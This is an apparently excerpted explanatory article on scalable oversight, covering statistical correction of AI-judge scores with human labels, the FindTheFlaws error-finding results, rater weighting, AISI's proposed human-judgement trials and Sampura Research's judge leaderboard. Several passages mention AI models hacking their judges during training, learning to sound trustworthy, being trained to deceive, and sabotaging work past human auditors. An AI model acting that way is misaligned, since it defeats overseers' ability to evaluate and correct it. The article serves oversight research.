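The AI judge passes 400 of these 500 and people pass 340, so it passes 12 points too many. The corrected estimate is 80 − 12 = 68%, with a margin of error of about 3.7 points. The margin would have been 4.1 points with the 500 human verdicts alone, and 0.8 points with the 10,000 AI verdicts alone, but around a biased estimate of 80%.

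The AI verdicts helped surprisingly little. A rule of thumb from the power analysis by Chen and colleagues explains why. When AI verdicts are plentiful and optimally weighted, they save a share of human labels equal to about R², the squared correlation between AI and human verdicts. In the example, the AI judge agrees with people 82% of the time, but R² is only 0.32, so its verdicts save at most about a third of the labels.

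*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if an AI judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it assesses, using human labels to correct the judge's scores can't cut the number of labels needed by more than half. The paper also shows that high agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee a small bias. A judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time could overstate or understate a model's pass rate by as much as 15 points.

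Such a judge can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose it marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each model's answer with its own, and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. Better models then disagree with the judge more often, so they get lower scores.

With very few human labels, the correction may do more harm than good. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 for this reason, though 15 labels would leave a very wide margin of error.

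More labels don't remove systematic human error, because the method treats the human verdict as the truth. Suppose only 60% of the outputs are sound, but people pass 68% because confident conclusions mislead them. The corrected estimate will also be 68%. With 5,000 human checks instead of 500, the laboratory would be more certain of the same wrong number. It could have experts check some of the raters' verdicts and correct those in the same way, but any mistake the experts share would remain.

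The method also corrects only an average. In the example, it shows that the AI judge passes too many outputs but doesn't identify which of the 8,000 it passed are bad, so it can't by itself correct the rewards in training. It is better suited to monitoring. A laboratory could have people check a fresh sample periodically during training, and a growing gap between their judgments and the AI judge's would be a warning of judge hacking.

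### Marking the errors

To improve a protocol, researchers need to know why judges fail as well as how often. Suppose judges reject 80 of 100 flawed reports but can name the real mistake in only 40 of those 80. They rejected the other 40 for a bad reason or on a hunch, and a debater could probably persuade them to accept those reports.

The FindTheFlaws datasets allow this kind of test on difficult material. Recchia and colleagues asked AI models whether each solution in the datasets was sound and, if not, what was wrong with it. Another AI model checked whether the answer matched the experts' description of the error.

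| Dataset | Items that passed the experts' checks | Best model named the error | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 222 solutions | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science | 382 solutions | 69% | 79%* |
| Theorem-based problems | 190 solutions | 87% | 91%* |
| Arguments about programs | 1,266 samples | 77% | 60% |
| Law | 522 sentences | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 1,218 sentences | 87% | 87% |
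| Surgery | 2,282 sentences | 82% | 85% |

*These two figures come from OpenAI's o3 model, which could compare the flawed solution with a correct one.

The best models matched or beat the human experts on most of the sets, and stronger models have come out since. But the human baselines are modest. The one for the medical exam questions comes from a single clinician, and a panel might have done much better.

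Recognising a flawed solution and explaining its flaw turned out to be different skills. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at finding the error. The hardest test used arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model found the real problem in 40% of these arguments, and the experts found it in 26%. People and models both tended to overlook bad reasoning when they agreed with the conclusion. A rater in the honesty project who already believes that the training method works could easily make the same mistake.

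The datasets still suit trials with weaker judges, including people who don't know the subject, although the best models now do well on them. Experimenters could give some non-experts a critic and others a debate, then compare how many real errors each group finds. Recchia and colleagues warn that errors planted by people or produced by today's models may differ from those of a model trained to deceive.

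### Learning from the best judges

Some people judge much better than others, and records of how the best judges work could help train AI judges. Useful records would show which claims a judge checked first, what they looked up and what changed their mind. Google DeepMind's AI fact-checker learned partly from human demonstrations of this kind. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu et al., 2026) reports that developers often prefer training a judge on examples of judging to instructing a frontier model, because training gives better results with smaller models and makes common biases less of a problem.

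The best judges are hard to identify because high scores on a short test can come from luck. Suppose 100 raters are all right 70% of the time, and each answers 20 test questions. The top ten will average about 87% through luck alone, and copying their methods would teach an AI judge nothing useful. The laboratory should therefore test the top scorers on new questions before using their methods, and check that an AI judge trained on those methods beats one trained on an average rater's.

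Good judges can also count for more in a vote. If raters make independent errors, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first always outvotes the other two, and the group is right 90% of the time. With equal votes it would be right only 79% of the time.

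Calibration lets a laboratory weight each verdict separately. If a rater is right only 70% of the time when they say they are 90% sure, such a verdict should get the weight for 70%. To measure this, the laboratory has to mix in questions with known answers that are as hard as the real ones. Even with 50 of them, the estimate of a rater's accuracy would typically be off by about six percentage points. Weighting made little difference for the human juries in the trial by Carro and colleagues.

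### What AISI wants tested

AISI proposes several experiments on human judgement, including one on whether giving raters more time to reflect is worth collecting fewer ratings. Ideally, raters would decide quickly on very easy and very hard questions, where extra time helps least, but it isn't clear that they can tell which questions those are. AISI also asks which questions people should put to a strong model to find out whether it is right, and whether discussing preferences before rating improves the result.

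One of AISI's questions is whether surface features, such as tone or crispness, indicate how trustworthy an AI model is. People can sometimes judge a human expert this way, even without understanding the subject. Relying on these features in training would be risky, because a model rewarded for sounding trustworthy will learn to sound that way.

AISI also wants trials of human auditors who look for sabotage by AI agents. Almost everything an auditor sees will be harmless, which makes it hard to stay alert. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and an auditor reads 200 a day, they will see a harmful one about once a week. Planting known faults among the real actions might keep auditors attentive and would also show how many they catch.

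### Sampura Research and the problem of a fixed target

Sampura Research, a nonprofit founded by former Google employees Rishub Jain and Joshua Jacob, announced its plans in August 2026. It has an initial grant of $11 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, including $7 million for the first year. For its first six months, it plans to focus on building better judges, whether human, AI or a combination, and to rank them on a public leaderboard. The founders accept that AI may be the best judge of AI, but don't want to assume so from the start.

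One reader of the announcement objected that the leaderboard would need a lot of human labelling on subjects where reasonable people disagree, such as cultural bias or dependence on AI companions. A judge could then lose points for disagreeing with the labellers' values. Sampura could reduce this problem by scoring factual questions separately from questions of value, and by publishing how much different groups agreed. Another reader asked whether Sampura would also record how people want a judge to reason, since their stated preferences may conflict with their choices.

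Examples with a known fault avoid some of the disagreement. Manifund's *human ai complementarity for identifying harm* describes a project that planned to create them by tampering with existing material. The project was looking for tasks on which people and AI systems each score below 70%, to leave room for a combination of the two to do better.

The other main objection was about optimising for a fixed measure. Sampura plans to improve its judges by "hill-climbing", which means making repeated changes and keeping those that raise the score. A reader pointed out that this could reproduce the problem the judges are meant to solve, because a method can overfit to the quirks of a leaderboard just as a model learns the quirks of a judge. Keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly would help. Letting an adversary attack the leading judges would be better still, because a high score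 on fixed examples is weak evidence that a judge can withstand a model trained to fool it.

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, doubts that general benchmarks are the right approach. She compares AI evaluation to drug testing, where regulators assess a drug for a particular illness, dose and type of patient. Similarly, a judge that is good at spotting harmful medical advice may be poor at assessing research.

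### What the data costs and how long it lasts

Short trials are affordable. The first freelancers in *Confirmation bias* earned at least $840 for 48 questions, or $17.50 per question. At that rate, the 2,940 judgements needed to detect a rise from 60% to 65% between two groups would cost about $51,000, plus the experts' work on the answer key. Tasks that take days are too slow for samples of that size, so researchers will have to use short tasks to test for small effects and keep long tasks for large ones.

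How quickly the data goes out of date depends on its purpose. Correct answers and marked errors stay valid, although the tasks may become too easy for the newest models. Measurements of how much a form of AI help improves accuracy go out of date sooner, as Google DeepMind found once its raters had practised.

Labels for training or checking an AI judge may go out of date fastest, a problem Singh and colleagues study as "future-proofing". A laboratory needs a steady supply of new labels throughout training, and small samples reveal only large changes. With the figures from the earlier example, checking 500 outputs early in training and another 500 late would reliably detect only a change of about seven points or more in the AI judge's bias.
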